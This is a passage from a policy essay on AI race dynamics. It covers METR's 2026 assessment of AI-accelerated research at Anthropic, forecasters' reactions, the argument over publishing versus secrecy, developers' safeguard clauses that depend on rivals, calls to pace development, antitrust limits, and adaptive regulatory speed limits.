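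A rival would want to know which figure was right. Suppose Birch is six months ahead of Alder at the speed both used to develop, and Birch still develops at that speed. Alder would catch up in 20 months if it now develops at 1.3 times the old speed, in six months at twice the speed, and in three months at three times the speed. Birch might rush out its next model if Alder would catch up in three months, but carry on as planned if it had 20.

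Anthropic's redactions hid its methods, but the public version still contained hints. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of it. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, though Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding. A competitor could conclude that it should give its own researchers more AI help, but this idea was hardly new to other developers. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI was already aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

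### How forecasters reacted

In August 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project reported that their expectations had barely changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Five days after METR published its assessment, they and their colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They said METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

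If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, it is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of the group's model, there was less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Zvi, by contrast, changed his expectations only slightly, because he thought the companies' own statements already pointed to a result like METR's.

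The forecasts are unusually direct evidence that a published estimate of a developer's private progress can change what informed outsiders believe. They aren't evidence that any rival sped up, because Lifland and colleagues don't run an AI company and responded by calling for developers to pause or substantially slow down.

Rival developers were probably less surprised, because they could compare METR's estimate with their own internal results. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published more detailed data two weeks later and reported only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. If both findings are right, OpenAI learned in November that Anthropic's progress was speeding up more than its own, and Anthropic learned the same from OpenAI's data. Either company might hurry or relax in response, depending on which it thinks is ahead. A few weeks is also too short for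 outsiders to see a change in training schedules.

### The case for and against publishing

METR's work revealed a gap between Anthropic's public statements and its private views. In August, the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

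Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and not what it had observed in current ones.

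METR (2026) had already criticized the company's reasoning in a May review of an earlier risk report, finding that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected, among other things, to the small sample in a staff survey. Without outside reviews, the public would have had only Anthropic's own assessment.

The main argument against publishing is that the headline could make rivals hurry. Redactions don't prevent this, because they hide the methods a rival might copy but leave in the conclusion that might alarm it. They also make the finding harder to trust. One sceptic of runaway AI progress complained that the report "is missing too much", and METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they should. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to like the result. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid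 Slowdown Calls*, the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may welcome news that its research is accelerating.

The argument for publishing seems stronger in this case. Competitors were the outsiders best placed to guess the result, since they use AI in the same way and hire from the same teams. The public and most officials could not have guessed it, and Anthropic had given them a more reassuring figure three months earlier. The argument would be weaker for a finding that rivals could not have anticipated, such as a new training method that made a model ten times cheaper.

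### Keeping progress secret

A developer worried about alarming its rivals could say nothing. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports this when a small lead decides the winner, because competitors who know they are close take more risks. Secrecy also prevents copying. The American patent reform described earlier sped up follow-on research by making inventions public sooner, which suggests that hiding technical results slows competitors. The reform doesn't show whether hiding a company's rate of progress would also slow them.

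Secrecy is the industry's normal practice, so developers have tried it more than any other policy considered here. Anthropic doubled its development speed while keeping most of its progress private. Secrecy hasn't been enough to keep the industry slow, though the industry might have moved even faster if everyone had published everything.

Secrecy also has costs. Rivals who can't see a developer's progress may overestimate it, as American officials did with Soviet missiles. A developer that can hide its progress for longer also gains more by cheating on an agreement to slow down. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, adds that a widening gap between a company's internal models and those available to the public could give the company great economic power or a large advantage in hacking. If a model helps build its successor, officials who first hear of it at launch may already be a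 generation behind.

A developer can hide its progress from competitors and still show it to a government. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see everything METR saw. Lawmakers could then judge the redacted evidence for themselves, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers' policies allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors don't match them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, which also covered a competitor that was on track to cross a danger threshold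 soon. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, most recently in July 2026.

Developers can test a system that a rival has released, but they have to guess what a rival is about to achieve. Under Anthropic's 2024 wording, a developer could have loosened its safeguards because it misread a rival's chip order. OpenAI's wording required an actual release, so a rumour would not have justified loosening safeguards.

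Clauses like these could discourage recklessness, since a developer that drops its safeguards knows that others may follow. They could also give each company an excuse to blame another. No company appears to have invoked one publicly, so there is no evidence of either effect. Because the clauses concern precautions, a developer could keep every safeguard its policy requires while buying chips and training models as fast as it can.

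### The calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

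IFP takes the risks seriously but finds the term "pacing" too vague, and objects that the employees gave no specific justification for the claims in their letter. It also warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. It proposes a conditional version of pacing. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. This would count as pacing even if AI still improved much faster than it does today.

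Other critics doubt that the danger is so close. According to Mother Jones, they argue that recent progress has depended on huge increases in money and computing that may not continue, and that gains on simulated tests are harder to find in real-world data. IFP notes that in August Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up, though Epoch AI could test only models that developers had made available. A company that accepts these arguments has little reason to give up revenue to pace development.

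Many of IFP's 23 recommendations are about finding out what companies and countries are doing. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. It also proposes an experimental data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Such a site might let Birch confirm that Alder wasn't carrying out a prohibited training run, without learning what Alder was running instead. The technology is not ready, and IFP proposes prizes and research programmes to develop it.

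METR's data show no sign that Amodei's call slowed his own company. This is not a fair test, because the data end only about seven weeks after his essay and he was asking the whole industry to slow down together.

Competitors may also suspect that a company making such a call is exaggerating the danger to slow them down, as in the early-warning model. Patell and Guest's game suggests that a promise of restraint reassures others only if breaking it would bring a heavy penalty, and a voluntary slowdown has no set penalty.

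### Antitrust limits on agreeing to slow down

Companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. A court might treat an agreement to delay better models the same way, or it might weigh the agreement's effects before deciding. A safety motive would not necessarily make the agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

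Competitors may legally share some information, and courts generally worry less about old or aggregated figures than about current and future plans. But a developer that wants to know whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace needs to know about the rival's next training run, chip orders and launch date, which are the plans that are legally riskiest to share.

American antitrust law has exceptions. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. A 2015 law also let companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. An AI exemption modelled on the 2015 law would let Alder warn Birch about a dangerous capability, but wouldn't let them agree on how fast to develop. An exemption that covered agreements on speed would allow the largest developers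 to restrict competition jointly, so the government would have to supervise them closely.

A developer can avoid antitrust problems by slowing down alone, because antitrust law targets agreements. It can also give its plans to an independent evaluator that publishes only combined figures for the industry, but these wouldn't reveal which company had broken a commitment.

### A speed limit that works whatever companies believe

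If a government sets the pace of development, companies don't need to agree on anything. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) works out how a regulator should set the pace when a firm knows more than the regulator does. In the model, the firm irreversibly scales up a technology that may turn out to be harmful, and it learns about the dangers both by scaling up and by waiting. It may care less than society about the harm, or gain more from success. In each period, the regulator caps how far the firm can scale up, and the firm chooses freely below that cap. The regulator adjusts later caps as evidence arrives.

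The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the firm itself using only its own information. Suppose scaling up is worth 10 to society if the technology is safe and −10 if it is dangerous, while the firm would gain 10 or lose only 2. Society should go ahead if the technology is more than 50% likely to be safe, but the firm will want to go ahead if it is more than about 17% likely to be safe. If the regulator thinks the chance is 60%, it allows the firm to proceed.

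If the firm has private evidence that the chance is only 10%, it holds back, as society would want. If its evidence indicates a 30% chance, it goes ahead even though society would prefer it to stop. But without this evidence, the regulator would have gone ahead too. The regulator therefore does no worse than if it had run the firm itself, and sometimes does better.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including any tax, has a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive speed limit. The worst case covers anything the firm might learn and any difference between its interests and society's that the model allows. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon for a better one. They add that slowing down can give society time to develop protections, and that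 their results still hold when it does.

Their model has only one firm, so it doesn't show how rivals would behave under a cap. If Alder and Birch were both already at the cap, neither could respond to the other's breakthrough by speeding up, but a company below the cap still could. Competition would make this more likely, because a company that waits for more evidence may lose customers to one that doesn't. The regulator would then lose some of the benefit of companies' own caution.

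No government has imposed such a limit on frontier AI, so there is no evidence of how well it would work. A regulator would have to measure the capability of unreleased models, and even METR, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, could say only that progress was between 1.3 and 3 times its old speed. A cap on training compute would be easier to enforce, but a developer that learned to train the same model with a quarter of the chips could make much faster progress without exceeding the cap.
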